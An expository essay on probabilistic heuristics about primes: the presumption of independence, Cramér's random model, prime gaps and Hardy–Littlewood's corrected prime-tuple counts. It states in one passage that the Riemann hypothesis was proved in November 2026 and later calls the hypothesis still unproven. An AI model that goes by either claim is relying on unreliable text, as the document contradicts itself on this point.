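# Probabilistic heuristics about the primes as a model for defeasible argument

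## What does it mean to treat the primes as random?

A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11. Number theorists ask how many primes there are of various kinds, such as pairs that differ by 2, and how far apart neighbouring primes can be. The answers are hard to prove, so mathematicians usually predict them first, by pretending that chance decides which numbers are prime. In this kind of argument, called a probabilistic heuristic, they treat parts of a fixed mathematical fact as random, and treat parts with no known connection as independent. Such arguments are defeasible, meaning that they give good reason for a conclusion but further considerations can still overturn it.

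These heuristics also interest researchers outside number theory. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) sought a general theory of this kind of reasoning and discussed machine learning as one possible use. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that researches AI safety. How encouraging the primes are for that project depends on what the heuristics assume, and on how often and why they have failed.

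Treating the primes as random seems odd at first, because chance plays no part in whether a number is prime. The number 1,000,003 is prime, so what could it mean to give it a 1 in 14 chance of being prime?

In one sense, treating the primes as random is harmless. If we draw a whole number from 1 to N at random, with each equally likely, then "the number drawn is prime" is an ordinary random event, and its probability is the proportion of primes up to N. All the randomness comes from the draw. The pretence starts when someone needs to know how likely two such events are to occur together and has no way to work it out.

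### How dense the primes are

Primes thin out as the numbers grow. The first thousand whole numbers contain 168 primes, the second thousand 135, and the tenth thousand 112. The prime number theorem gives the long-run rate. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x and log is the natural logarithm, then the ratio of π(x) to x/log x tends to 1 as x grows. According to slides from CTNT (2018), a summer school in number theory, Gauss, Legendre and Dirichlet formulated the statement between the 1790s and the 1820s, and Hadamard and de la Vallée-Poussin proved it in 1896.

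Near a large number n, about one integer in every log n is prime. The natural logarithm of one million is 13.8, so near one million about 1 integer in 14 is prime. Near one trillion, which has twice as many zeros, the proportion is about 1 in 28.

Because the density of primes keeps falling, adding up 1/log t over the whole range gives a better estimate of π(x) than using its value at the end. This sum is the logarithmic integral, Li(x) = ∫₂ˣ dt/log t. There are 78,498 primes up to one million; x/log x gives about 72,400, and Li(x) about 78,630. Casselman, in *Why Do We Expect Lots of Twin Primes?*, plots all three functions up to 10,000. At that scale Li(x) seems to fit almost perfectly, but a closer view shows the true count rising in irregular steps a little below the smooth curve. The gap between them keeps changing without any obvious pattern, and this irregularity leads people to describe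 the primes in terms of chance.

### The presumption of independence

Twin primes are pairs (n, n+2) in which both numbers are prime, such as 11 and 13. If we draw n at random from the numbers up to N, n and n+2 each have a chance of about 1/log N of being prime. The chance that both are prime is the number of twin pairs with n up to N, divided by N, but the prime number theorem doesn't give this value.

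Christiano and colleagues name the usual way out the presumption of independence. Given estimates for the probabilities of A and of B, and no knowledge of how the two are related, presume that

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B),

and revise the estimate if a relation later turns up. They also state the rule for quantities that are not simple yes-or-no events. If X and Y are two quantities and E[X] is the average (expected) value of X, then without information about how they vary together the default guess is

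E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y].

The rule for events is a special case. If X is 1 when n is prime and 0 otherwise, and Y is defined the same way for n+2, then XY is 1 exactly when both numbers are prime. The general form also covers quantities such as the velocities of air molecules in a room, which physicists treat as uncorrelated.

A proof checker gives no verdict on a statement without a proof, but anyone who wants to make a best guess needs a default. Christiano and colleagues argue that, with no evidence of a positive or negative correlation, there is no reason to lean either way, so the default is to assume independence and multiply the probabilities. This argument shows why independence is the natural starting point, but not that unknown correlations tend to be small, which is a claim about mathematics that only a track record could support.

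The idea predates ARC's 2022 work, as ARC acknowledges. Tao (2012), in *The probabilistic heuristic justification of the ABC conjecture*, had already stated it as a working rule with two parts. The "basic heuristic" is that events with no obvious reason to be strongly correlated should behave as if they were independent. The "advanced heuristic" is that events with an obvious correlation, but no further suspected ones, should behave as if they were independent once one has accounted for whatever causes the correlation. Tao calls the rule extremely vague and concedes that what counts as an "obvious reason" is subjective. Mathematicians have long managed with that vagueness, but a program could not, so ARC wanted a formal estimator.

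The basic heuristic for twin primes treats n and n+2 as independently prime, each with probability about 1/log N. The chance that both are prime is then about 1/log²N, so there should be about N/log²N twin pairs up to N.

For N = 100,000 the formula gives about 754, but Casselman reports that the true number is 1,224. Part of the shortfall comes from using the density at 100,000 for the whole range. Adding up 1/log²t over the range, much as Li(x) adds up 1/log t for single primes, raises the estimate to about 946. Nearly all the rest comes from correlations between the primality of n and n+2, which Hardy and Littlewood correct for by multiplying the estimate by about 1.32. The crude argument therefore gets only the order of magnitude right. Tao describes the basic heuristic similarly, as often inaccurate in quantity but still reasonably good on qualitative questions.

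The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many twin primes. The heuristic argument for it requires a second independence assumption, now between one pair and the next. By the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, if the probabilities of a sequence of independent events add up to infinity, then with probability 1 infinitely many of the events happen. The probabilities here are 1/log²n, and the first N of them add up to at least about N/log²N, which grows without limit. The heuristic therefore gives the twin prime conjecture probability 1.

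### The same argument one step over

The same reasoning applies if n+2 is replaced by n+1. The chance that each of n and n+1 is prime is about 1/log N, so there should be about N/log²N pairs of primes that differ by 1 up to N. For N = 1,000,000 that is about 5,200 pairs. The sum diverges as before, so with probability 1 there are infinitely many such pairs.

The only two consecutive numbers that are both prime are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. Both Casselman and Christiano and colleagues use this example. It is silly, but it deserves attention because every step that fails in it is also a step in the twin prime argument. The arithmetic and the density of the primes were correct. The mistake was multiplying the probabilities, and it could not be detected from the numbers the calculation produced.

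The advanced heuristic corrects both estimates by taking parity into account. All primes past 2 are odd, so an odd number near N is prime with probability about 2/log N, twice the overall rate. If n is odd, then n+2 is also odd, so the estimate for twin primes becomes ½ × (2/log N)², or 2/log²N, double the first estimate. Accounting for the other small primes lowers the coefficient from 2 to the 1.32 above. If n is odd, then n+1 is even, so the estimate for consecutive primes drops to zero.

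A false assumption of independence can still lead to the right answer. A number x is prime if no smaller prime divides it. A prime p divides one number in p, so if divisibility by different primes were independent, the chance that x is prime would be the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p below x. This product depends on the density of the smaller primes, which can be estimated the same way, and Christiano and colleagues note that solving the resulting recurrence gives 1/log x, the correct density. But when Ekedahl puts the actual primes into the product in *Prime number heuristics*, it comes to about 0.56/log x. Using only the primes up to √x, which is enough because every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, gives 1.12/log x, which is closer but still wrong. The trouble is with the large primes, since no number up to x can have two different prime factors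 above √x, though independence would allow it. The heuristic therefore reaches a true conclusion through an intermediate formula that is off by nearly half, so a correct prediction is weaker evidence for the assumptions behind it than one might hope.

### Chance and defeat

Christiano and colleagues use these examples to distinguish heuristic estimates that are wrong by chance from those that are wrong because the argument left something out. Much of the later discussion depends on this distinction.

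The first source of uncertainty is chance, which the probabilities in the argument do measure. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the basic heuristic gives each n about a 1 in 100 chance of starting a twin prime pair, so we expect roughly one pair in the interval, though finding none or two would not be surprising. If the pairs fell independently, their number would roughly follow a Poisson distribution (the usual law for counts of rare independent events) with mean 1, and there would be no pairs about 37% of the time.

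These probabilities do not measure the other sort of uncertainty, which is whether the independence assumption holds. Someone who assumes independence and concludes that there are infinitely many prime pairs (n, n+1) with probability 1 has calculated correctly, but that probability doesn't account for the chance that the assumption is wrong. Noticing that one of n and n+1 is always even completely overturns the estimate. Christiano and colleagues say that their probabilities leave this possibility out, and that until the twin prime conjecture is proved, nobody can rule out a new consideration that totally changes the estimate.

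In practice, it can be hard to tell chance from a missed correlation. The interval from 10,000 to 10,100 contains four twin prime pairs, beginning at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. Under a Poisson law with mean 1, the probability of four or more is about 2%. Correcting for small primes raises the expected number to about 1.6 and the probability to about 7%, so the excess seems to be partly luck and partly a missed correlation. A single short interval can't settle the question. But for the pairs (n, n+1), the heuristic predicts thousands and the count stays at one, so chance is no longer a serious explanation.

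The calculation gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1, but an honest probability would have to be about something else. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, argues that when mathematicians judge how likely a statement is, they are referring less to its truth than to whether there is likely to be a reason for it. On this view, doubt about the twin prime conjecture is mostly doubt about whether some undiscovered structure stops the pairs from appearing, as parity does for consecutive numbers. This seems closer to how people actually hold these beliefs, though it doesn't give them a way to calculate the probability.

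The heuristic derives the expected number of twin primes from the density of the primes, so it would work the same way even if nobody had ever looked for a pair. Someone who lists many twin primes and expects more is instead generalising from observed cases.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The density 1/log n is a theorem and needs no heuristic. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how far the actual count of primes can stray from the count this density predicts. It is usually stated in terms of the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … extended to complex numbers s. The hypothesis is that every zero of this function has real part ½, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Equivalently, π(x) and Li(x) never differ by more than a constant times √x · log x.

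An error of about the square root of x has only about half as many digits as x. Up to one million, Li(x) overshoots the number of primes by about 130, while the square root is 1,000. Up to one trillion, it is off by about 38,000 in a total of 37.6 billion primes. Picking the primes by independent, suitably weighted coin tosses would also produce errors of roughly square-root size.

The Riemann Hypothesis is now a theorem. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and proof are correct. The release also covers the corresponding hypothesis for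 Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that give the same control over primes in fixed-step sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists that result among the five theorems he checked, and Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), repeated the checks without finding an error. Rubinstein has since checked a much shorter version, about 76,000 lines long, which Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted on 25 November.

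A square-root bound on the count of primes partly vindicates treating them as random when estimating totals, but it neither supports nor undermines the presumption of independence. Suppose we moved the larger member of every twin pair down by one, so that 11 and 13 became 11 and 12. The number of entries up to any x would change by at most 1, so the new list would satisfy the same square-root bound, but beyond the first few entries, no two of its members would differ by 2.

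## What does Cramér's model predict?

Counting the primes up to x reveals little about the gaps between them. To predict those gaps, number theorists use a random set in place of the primes, and the standard model comes from the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér. In *On the order of magnitude of the difference between consecutive prime numbers*, Cramér (1936) included each whole number n from 3 upwards in the set with probability 1/log n, independently of the others. (The model starts at 3 because 1/log 2 is about 1.44, which can't be a probability.) The set therefore thins out at the same rate as the primes. The model applies the presumption of independence to all numbers at once, whereas the twin prime argument applied it to one pair.

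Two people who toss all the coins will get different sets, so the model can't predict whether a particular number is prime. But some properties hold with probability 1, for example that the set is infinite. To use the model, one proves that the random set has some property with probability 1, then conjectures that the primes have it too. After proving his result about gaps in the random set, Cramér suggested only that for the primes "some similar relation may hold", a remark that Banks, Ford and Tao (2019) quote in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models*.

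The rule can't be right for every property. With probability 1, the random set differs from the primes somewhere, but the primes themselves don't have this property. Pintz (2007), in *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes*, describes the model as a good imitation only "in certain problems". Deciding which problems those are takes judgement, as does applying Tao's rule about "obvious reasons" for a correlation.

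### The largest gaps

Near x, each number stays out of the random set with probability 1 − 1/log x. Because the tosses are independent, g consecutive numbers all stay out with probability

(1 − 1/log x)^g ≈ e^(−g/log x).

If we write the length of the run as g = c·log²x, the exponent becomes −c·log x, and the probability is x^(−c).

Near one million, log²x is about 191. By this approximation, a run of 191 numbers is empty with probability one in a million. Such a run could start at about a million places up to that point, so we should expect about one empty run. More generally, the expected number of starting places up to N for empty runs of length c log²N is about N^(1−c). *Large gaps in sets of primes and other sequences I* (Ford, 2018) bases its sketch of Cramér's proof on this count. For N = one trillion, the expected number is about 250 when c = 0.8 but only 0.004 when c = 1.2. As N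 grows, it increases without limit for c = 0.8 and shrinks to zero for c = 1.2.

The Borel–Cantelli lemma lets us go from an expected number of events to a statement that holds with probability 1. The twin prime argument used the half of the lemma that covers independent events whose probabilities add up to infinity. The other half, which doesn't require independence, is that if the probabilities add up to a finite number, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. This is because the chance that any event after the Nth happens is at most the sum of the remaining probabilities, and that sum shrinks to zero as N grows.

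The probability that the c·log²n numbers after n all stay out of the set is about n^(−c). The sum of n^(−c) over all n is finite exactly when c is greater than 1. So for c = 1.01, only finitely many runs that long occur. For c = 0.99 the sum is infinite, but the runs starting at n and at n+1 are far from independent because they share nearly all their numbers. Runs laid end to end share no numbers, so they are independent. There are fewer of them, by a factor of about log²n, but their probabilities still add up to infinity, so infinitely many of them are empty.

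With probability 1, then, the largest gaps in the random set are about log²x. Cramér's conjecture is the same statement for the primes. If p′ is the next prime after p,

lim sup (p′ − p)/log²p = 1,

which means that gaps exceed 0.99·log²p infinitely often but exceed 1.01·log²p only finitely often, and likewise for any other numbers just below and above 1. Some authors use the name for the weaker claim that gaps never exceed some fixed multiple of log²p.

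Apart from the gaps after 2, 3 and 7, the largest prime gap up to 10¹⁸ relative to log²p follows the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371, according to the tables that Banks and colleagues cite. That gap is 1,132, or 0.92 times log²p. The model itself predicts part of the shortfall. It has only about x/log x members up to x, and so only about that many gaps, which lowers the estimate for the largest gap from log²x to about log x·(log x − log log x). At this prime the refined formula gives about 1,105 and log²p gives 1,230. The fit is worse for smaller numbers. The largest gap below one million is 114, while the refined formula gives 155. Pintz calls the conjecture's agreement with the data "relatively good (although not very good)", which seems fair.

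### Typical gaps and short intervals

Record gaps are rare, and the model also covers ordinary ones. Take an interval near x whose length is λ·log x, for some fixed number λ. It contains λ·log x numbers, each with a chance of 1/log x, so on average λ of them are in the set. The count follows the Poisson law, so the probability of finding exactly k members is about

λ^k · e^(−λ)/k!.

Setting k = 0 gives the distribution of single gaps. The next member is more than λ average gaps away with probability e^(−λ), so about 14% of gaps should be more than twice the average, and about 39% should be less than half the average.

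Gauss was apparently looking for something similar. Soundararajan's *The distribution of prime numbers* describes how Gauss divided the numbers up to three million into blocks of 100 and counted how many blocks contained no primes, how many contained one, and so on.

A smaller version of this exercise starts at one million and divides the numbers into blocks of 14, which is about the average gap between primes there. The first 71 blocks contain 74 primes in total.

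| Primes in the block | Blocks expected from the Poisson law | Actual blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 19 |
| 1 | 26 | 34 |
| 2 | 13 | 14 |
| 3 or more | 6 | 4 |

The primes roughly follow the law. They are spread a little more evenly than it predicts, but with only 71 blocks this could easily be chance.

Longer intervals should contain close to their expected number of members, which is y/log x for an interval of length y. The typical deviation is about the square root of that number, so a single interval is likely to be near its average once y is well above log x. For every interval up to x to be near its average, y must be larger. There are about x places where an interval could start, so the probability that any given interval is far from its average must be well below 1/x. The chance that a count misses its average by a fraction δ is roughly e^(−δ²y/(2 log x)), which falls below 1/x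 once y exceeds (2/δ²)·log²x.

The model therefore predicts that all intervals of length y near x contain about y/log x primes, provided that y is much larger than log²x. Near one trillion, log²x is about 763, but keeping every interval within 10% of its average requires a length of about 153,000, roughly 200 times log²x. Intervals of that length contain about 5,500 members of the model's random set on average.

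### What mathematicians have proved about gaps

Proven bounds are far from log²p on both sides. Cramér showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the gap after a prime p is at most a constant times √p·log p. The hypothesis is still unproven, so his bound remains conditional. In 2001, Baker, Harman and Pintz proved a bound of a constant times p^0.525 without the hypothesis, which is weaker than Cramér's for large enough p.

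Still, √p is far larger than a power of log p when p is large. At the prime before the gap of 1,132, √p·log p is about 1.4 billion. Even the old conjecture that a prime always lies between consecutive squares is slightly beyond what the Riemann hypothesis implies, as Soundararajan points out in *Small gaps between prime numbers*. Consecutive squares near p are about 2√p apart, while Cramér's bound assuming the Riemann hypothesis has an extra factor of log p. Cramér's conjecture would easily settle the question for all large squares.

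To show that large gaps exist, mathematicians construct long runs of composite numbers. Let N be the product of all primes up to m. Then N+2, N+3, …, N+m are all composite, since each shares a prime factor with N. But N is roughly e^m, so the run has length about log N, which is only the average gap. In 1931 Westzynthius proved that some gaps exceed the average by as large a factor as we like, and later work has made that factor grow faster. The strongest result in the history given by Freiberg (2026), in *A tyro's approach to the tilted sieve*, appears in OpenAI's *Improved long gaps between primes*, with a proof by the AI model GPT-6 Astra. For large X, the largest gap up to X is at least a constant times

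log X · (log log X)² · (log log log log X)/(log log log X)².

To reach Cramér's prediction, the factor multiplying the first log X would have to be about as large as log X itself, but it is far smaller.

The model's prediction for typical gaps also implies that some gaps are tiny compared with the average. Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım proved in 2005 that such gaps exist.

### Even numbers

The model's obvious defect is that it ignores divisibility by 2, which is why the estimate for consecutive primes failed. With probability 1, about half of the random set is even. The uncorrected model therefore cannot be used to decide which patterns of neighbouring primes can occur. Hardy and Littlewood had already published a correction for such patterns in 1923.

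Even so, Pintz reports that until 1985 number theorists generally trusted the model on "global" questions, about primes in long intervals, and on "semi-global" ones, including short intervals and large gaps. They had a decent reason, because repairing the parity problem barely changes the model's predictions about counts and gaps. Suppose we toss coins only for the odd numbers and double each probability to 2/log x. Any interval then has half as many candidates, each twice as likely to be chosen, so the expected count stays the same. The chance that a run of g numbers is empty becomes (1 − 2/log x)^(g/2), which is again about e^(−g/log x). For the 71 blocks above, the expected numbers shift only from 26, 26, 13 and 6 to 24, 28, 14 and 5. We can also exclude the multiples of 3, of 5, or of any fixed list of small primes, and the changes cancel out in the same way. In 1976 Gallagher showed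 that the Poisson law also follows from Hardy and Littlewood's corrected conjecture.

The total count was another reason to trust the model. Banks and colleagues note that, with probability 1, the number of elements of the random set up to x stays about as close to Li(x) as the Riemann hypothesis requires the number of primes to be. Anyone who believed the hypothesis therefore already believed that the model was right about totals. But the cancellation argument covers only a fixed list of small primes, and in 1985 Maier used a list that grows with x to show that the model's prediction for short intervals is false.

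## How did Hardy and Littlewood correct the assumption of independence?

Excluding the multiples of a few small primes barely changes what Cramér's model predicts about counts and gaps, but it greatly changes what the model predicts about patterns of neighbouring primes. Hardy and Littlewood (1922), in *Some Problems of 'Partitio Numerorum'; III*, derived a formula for the size of this change. (Mathematicians usually date the paper 1923, the year of the journal volume.) Their derivation is difficult, but extending the parity correction to every prime is an easier way to reach the same formula.

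### One prime at a time

Take a pattern of k shifts. Twin primes are the pattern (0, 2), with k = 2. A random number escapes divisibility by a prime p with probability 1 − 1/p, so if the k numbers in the pattern were independent, all of them would escape with probability (1 − 1/p)^k. But the numbers move together. If the shifts leave v different remainders on division by p, then exactly v of the p possible remainders of n make some member of the pattern divisible by p, and the true probability that all of them escape is 1 − v/p. To allow for p, we multiply the independent estimate by

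(1 − v/p)/(1 − 1/p)^k.

For twin primes the first few factors are:

| p | v | True chance that both escape | Chance if independent | Factor | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 3/5 | 16/25 | 0.9375 | 1.406 |
| 7 | 2 | 5/7 | 36/49 | 0.972 | 1.367 |
| 11 | 2 | 9/11 | 100/121 | 0.99 | 1.354 |

The prime 2 helps, because n and n+2 are odd together. Every other prime hurts slightly. If 3 doesn't divide n, the chance that it divides n+2 rises from 1/3 to 1/2. For odd p the factor simplifies to 1 − 1/(p−1)², which approaches 1 so fast that the product settles down. It is about 1.3228 after all the primes below 100, and its limit is 1.3203236…

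Hardy and Littlewood called this limit the singular series, because they first obtained it as a sum. Half of it, 0.66016…, is the twin-prime constant. The corrected estimate for the number of twin primes up to N is 1.3203 × N/log²N or, more accurately, 1.3203 times the integral of 1/log²t from 2 to N.

For a fixed list of primes, the Chinese remainder theorem justifies multiplying the factors for different primes, so this step is not another presumption of independence. Take 2, 3, 5 and 7, whose product is 210. Among any 210 consecutive values of n, there are exactly 1 × 1 × 3 × 5 = 15 for which none of the four primes divides n or n+2. Of any 210 consecutive numbers, 48 are divisible by none of the four primes, so treating the conditions on n and n+2 as independent would give 48²/210, or about 10.97. The ratio of 15 to 10.97 is 1.367, as in the table.

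The ratio uses the small primes only to measure how far the pair departs from independence, and the density 1/log N comes from the prime number theorem. Multiplying the true chances instead, 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/5 × …, over all primes up to √N would give the wrong constant. Táfula (2015), in *An Elementary Heuristic for Hardy-Littlewood Extended Goldbach's Conjecture*, sketches the corresponding calculation for sums of two primes, which gives the right rate of growth but a constant about 26% too large. The product for a single prime is 12% too large, and that factor is squared for two primes.

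### Other patterns

For primes that differ by 6, only the factor at 3 changes. The numbers n and n+6 leave the same remainder on division by 3, so v is 1 instead of 2, and the factor is (2/3)/(4/9) = 1.5 instead of 0.75. Pairs that differ by 6 should therefore be twice as common as twins. Pairs that differ by 4 should be as common as twins, because 3 doesn't divide 4 either. In general, each odd prime p that divides the difference multiplies the twin-prime estimate by (p−1)/(p−2). Hardy and Littlewood report 121 pairs that differ by 4 and 241 that differ by 6 up to 5,000.

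The prime tuples conjecture extends this to every pattern. If S is the product of the factors over all primes, the number of n up to x for which every member of the pattern is prime is asymptotically

S × ∫₂ˣ dt/logᵏt,

provided that S is not zero. S is zero exactly when the shifts cover every remainder for some prime. The pattern (0, 2, 4) covers all three remainders on division by 3, so one of n, n+2 and n+4 is always a multiple of 3, and 3, 5, 7 is the only such triple of primes. A pattern with no such obstruction is called admissible. The pattern (0, 2, 6) is admissible, and so the conjecture implies that infinitely many triples like 11, 13, 17 exist.

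The same reasoning applies to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. To write n as m + (n − m), we need both parts to escape division by p, so m must avoid the remainders 0 and n. These coincide when p divides n. The predicted number of ways, counting order, is

1.3203 × n/log²n × the product of (p−1)/(p−2) over the odd primes p that divide n.

Numbers with many small prime factors should therefore have many more representations than their neighbours. In Hardy and Littlewood's table, which also counts powers of primes, 8,190 (2 × 3² × 5 × 7 × 13) has 604 representations against a predicted 597. Its neighbour 8,192, a power of 2, has 182 against a predicted 171.

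Other mathematicians had proposed formulas of this shape with different constants. Sylvester's constant, from 1871, was 12% larger than Hardy and Littlewood's. Hardy and Littlewood proved that if any formula of this shape is right, the constant must be 1.3203. They added up the number of representations over all even n up to x. Nearly every pair of primes with a sum of at most x appears exactly once in that total, so the prime number theorem determines the total, and a wrong constant would give a different one. This kind of check on a heuristic is useful, but it assumes that the formula has the right shape.

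The correction needs only a small change for polynomials. For primes of the form m² + 1, let v be the number of remainders of m on division by p for which p divides m² + 1. No square is one less than a multiple of 3, so v = 0 at p = 3 and the factor is 1/(2/3) = 1.5. At p = 5 there are two such remainders, 2 and 3, and the factor is 0.75. Hardy and Littlewood's formula predicts 302.6 primes of this form below nine million, and their helpers found 301. For pairs of primes m² + 1 and m² + 3, the prediction was 48.9 and the count was 57, which Hardy and Littlewood called "perhaps a little disappointing". If such pairs fell independently, an excess of eight would be only a little more than one standard deviation.

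In 1962 Paul Bateman and Roger Horn combined all these cases into one conjecture about k different polynomials, none of which factorises. Let v be the number of remainders of n modulo p for which p divides at least one of the polynomials' values. They conjectured that the number of n up to x for which all k values are prime is approximately the tuples formula divided by the product of the polynomials' degrees. The division is needed because a value of size n^d has a logarithm d times that of n.

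The condition about factorising matters because m² − 1 = (m − 1)(m + 1) is never prime once m is above 2. No single prime rules out prime values of m² − 1, because every factor in the product is positive. But the factors at odd primes p are (p−2)/(p−1), which approach 1 so slowly that the whole product shrinks to zero. The combined effect of the small primes therefore reflects the factorisation, even though it was not an input to the calculation.

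### The circle method

Hardy and Littlewood didn't argue this way. In a footnote, they remark that probability is "not a notion of pure mathematics, but of philosophy or physics", and point out that earlier probabilistic arguments about primes had led to wrong constants. Casselman traces the elementary derivation to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, who suggested it just after the Second World War.

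Their own tool was the circle method. In outline, it starts from the sum

F(θ) = Σ log p × e^(2πipθ)

over the primes up to N. Each prime contributes an arrow of length log p, turned through pθ full turns. If we multiply |F(θ)|² by e^(2πihθ) and average over all θ between 0 and 1, every pair of primes cancels out except those that differ by h. The average is therefore a weighted count of exactly the pairs we want.

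F is large when many arrows point the same way, which happens when θ is close to a fraction with a small denominator. At θ = 0 all the arrows line up, and F is about N. At θ = 1/2 every odd prime gives an arrow pointing backwards, so F is about −N. At θ = 1/3 the primes split evenly between two directions 120 degrees apart, so the arrows partly cancel and F is about −N/2.

Squaring these values and adding the contributions gives the singular series term by term. For h = 2, the fractions 0 and 1/2 each contribute 1, for a total of 2. The fractions 1/3 and 2/3 together contribute −1/4, which gives the factor 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. For h = 6, the fractions 1/3 and 2/3 together contribute 1/2, which gives the factor 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. These are the same factors found above from remainders.

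Hardy and Littlewood couldn't show, without unproved assumptions, that the rest of the circle contributes little. For sums of three primes, they showed it by assuming a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, and Vinogradov later removed the assumption. For sums of two primes, their bound on the error was too large by a factor of about n^(1/4) even if they assumed the full hypothesis. Proving that hypothesis would therefore not be enough to turn their argument into a proof of the Goldbach or twin-prime formula.

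The agreement between the two derivations is reassuring, but they aren't independent evidence. Both use only how the primes are distributed among remainders, so both would leave out any other kind of correlation.

### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are the most demanding test. There are shortcuts for counting primes, but Oliveira e Silva notes in *Tables of values of pi(x) and of pi2(x)* that the only known way to count twin primes is to generate them all. The counts below up to 10¹⁵, and their differences from the prediction, come from Nicely's *A new error analysis for Brun's constant* (2001). The count for 10¹⁸ comes from *Number of twin prime pairs below 10^n* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), and the prediction beside it comes from evaluating the integral at 10¹⁸.

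| N | Twin pairs up to N | Hardy–Littlewood integral | Prediction minus count | N/log²N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 205 | 214 | 9 | 118 |
| 10⁶ | 8,169 | 8,248 | 79 | 5,239 |
| 10⁸ | 440,312 | 440,368 | 56 | 294,706 |
| 10¹⁰ | 27,412,679 | 27,411,417 | −1,262 | 18,861,170 |
| 10¹² | 1,870,585,220 | 1,870,559,867 | −25,353 | 1.31 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 1,177,209,242,304 | 1,177,208,491,861 | −750,443 | 838 billion |
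| 10¹⁸ | 808,675,888,577,436 | 808,675,901,493,606 | 12,916,170 | 582 trillion |

At 10¹⁸, Hardy and Littlewood's formula is off by about one part in 60 million. N/log²N is 42% too low at 10⁴ and still 28% too low at 10¹⁸. Even the integral, without the correction, is 24% too low at 10¹⁸, giving only 612 trillion.

The constant comes from a product over primes, not from fitting these counts. When Hardy and Littlewood published it, they could compare it only with counts up to one million. The errors are also about the size that chance would produce. If twin pairs fell independently, the typical error would be the square root of the count, and every difference in the table is smaller than that. Banks and colleagues state a similarly strong conjecture for all admissible patterns, with an error of not much more than √x.

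Pairs of primes that differ by 4 provide a separate check, since the prediction for them is the same as for twins. OEIS's *Number of prime pairs below 10^n having a difference of 4* lists 808,675,898,548,205 of them up to 10¹⁸, which is within about 10 million of the number of twins.

Numerical tests at small n can favor the wrong constant. For the values of n in Hardy and Littlewood's Goldbach table, Sylvester's wrong constant fits decidedly better than the right one if both multiply n/log²n, because that formula is too low at that size and his constant is too high, which partly makes up for it. Hardy and Littlewood replaced log²n by log²n − 2 log n, which removed most of the problem.

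Hardy and Littlewood found one odd result when they counted longer patterns. The pattern (0, 4, 6, 10) should be twice as common as (0, 2, 6, 8), because it leaves three different remainders on division by 5 instead of four. Up to one million, they report 316 groups of the first pattern and 166 of the second, against predictions of 342 and 171. Most of the first pattern's shortfall comes from the stretch between 800,000 and one million, which has 31 groups against a predicted 47. A Poisson count with mean 47 would be that low only about 1% of the time. They called the deficiency "curious" and did not pursue it, which seems right, because they had examined several patterns over many stretches, and one such result among them is weak evidence of a missing correlation.

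In *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes*, Brent (2014) tested the corrected prediction on a finer scale. He divided the ten million numbers starting at ten billion into 1,000 equal blocks and compared the number of twin pairs in each block with the prediction. The counts matched too closely for independent events, which would fit this well only about once in 8,000 trials. So the formula gives the right frequency of twin primes, but twin pairs still aren't quite independent of one another.

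### Why the gaps hardly change

Cramér's model predicts the distribution of ordinary gaps well, even though it omits corrections as large as 1.32 and 2.64. Gallagher's theorem of 1976 explains why. The average of the singular series over all patterns of k shifts between 1 and h tends to 1 as h grows.

For pairs, we can check one prime at a time that the correction factor averages to 1. At p = 2 the factor is 2 for even differences and 0 for odd ones, which averages to 1. At p = 3 it is 1.5 for one difference in three and 0.75 for the other two, which also averages to 1. This happens because, when the shifts are random as well as n, the shifted numbers have independent remainders and need no correction. Averaging the full singular series over all differences up to 6, 12 and 30 gives about 0.88, 0.92 and 0.97.

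Soundararajan describes how Gallagher got from patterns to gaps by computing the moments of the number of primes in a short interval, meaning the averages of its powers. Writing the number of primes as a sum of ones and zeros and raising it to the power r gives a sum over patterns of up to r shifts. Under the tuples conjecture, each pattern of k shifts contributes its singular series divided by logᵏN, compared with 1/logᵏN in Cramér's model. Since the singular series averages to 1, the totals agree. These moments determine a Poisson distribution, so in both cases the number of primes in intervals whose length is a fixed multiple of log N should follow the Poisson law.

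A false assumption of independence can therefore give correct answers to some questions and wrong answers to others. Cramér's model is wrong about nearly every individual pattern, but the errors cancel when the question involves all patterns equally. We can't tell from the model alone which questions are of this kind, and Gallagher needed the corrected conjecture to find out.

### Is the list of correlations complete?

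The derivation applies Tao's advanced heuristic. We account for the known correlation that each small prime creates between n and n+2, and then presume independence.

Táfula calls the unproved step in such an argument its "leap of faith". Here the step is needed when the list of primes gets long. Remainders on division by the primes up to 47 repeat with a period of about 6 × 10¹⁷, so the numbers up to 10¹⁸ contain a full period and the Chinese remainder theorem applies directly. Adding the next prime, 53, makes the period about 3 × 10¹⁹, which is longer than the range. But whether a number near 10¹⁸ is prime depends on every prime up to a billion, so we have to assume that a small piece of the period looks like the whole. Sieve theory justifies this assumption for many more primes than direct counting does, but not for all the primes up to √N.

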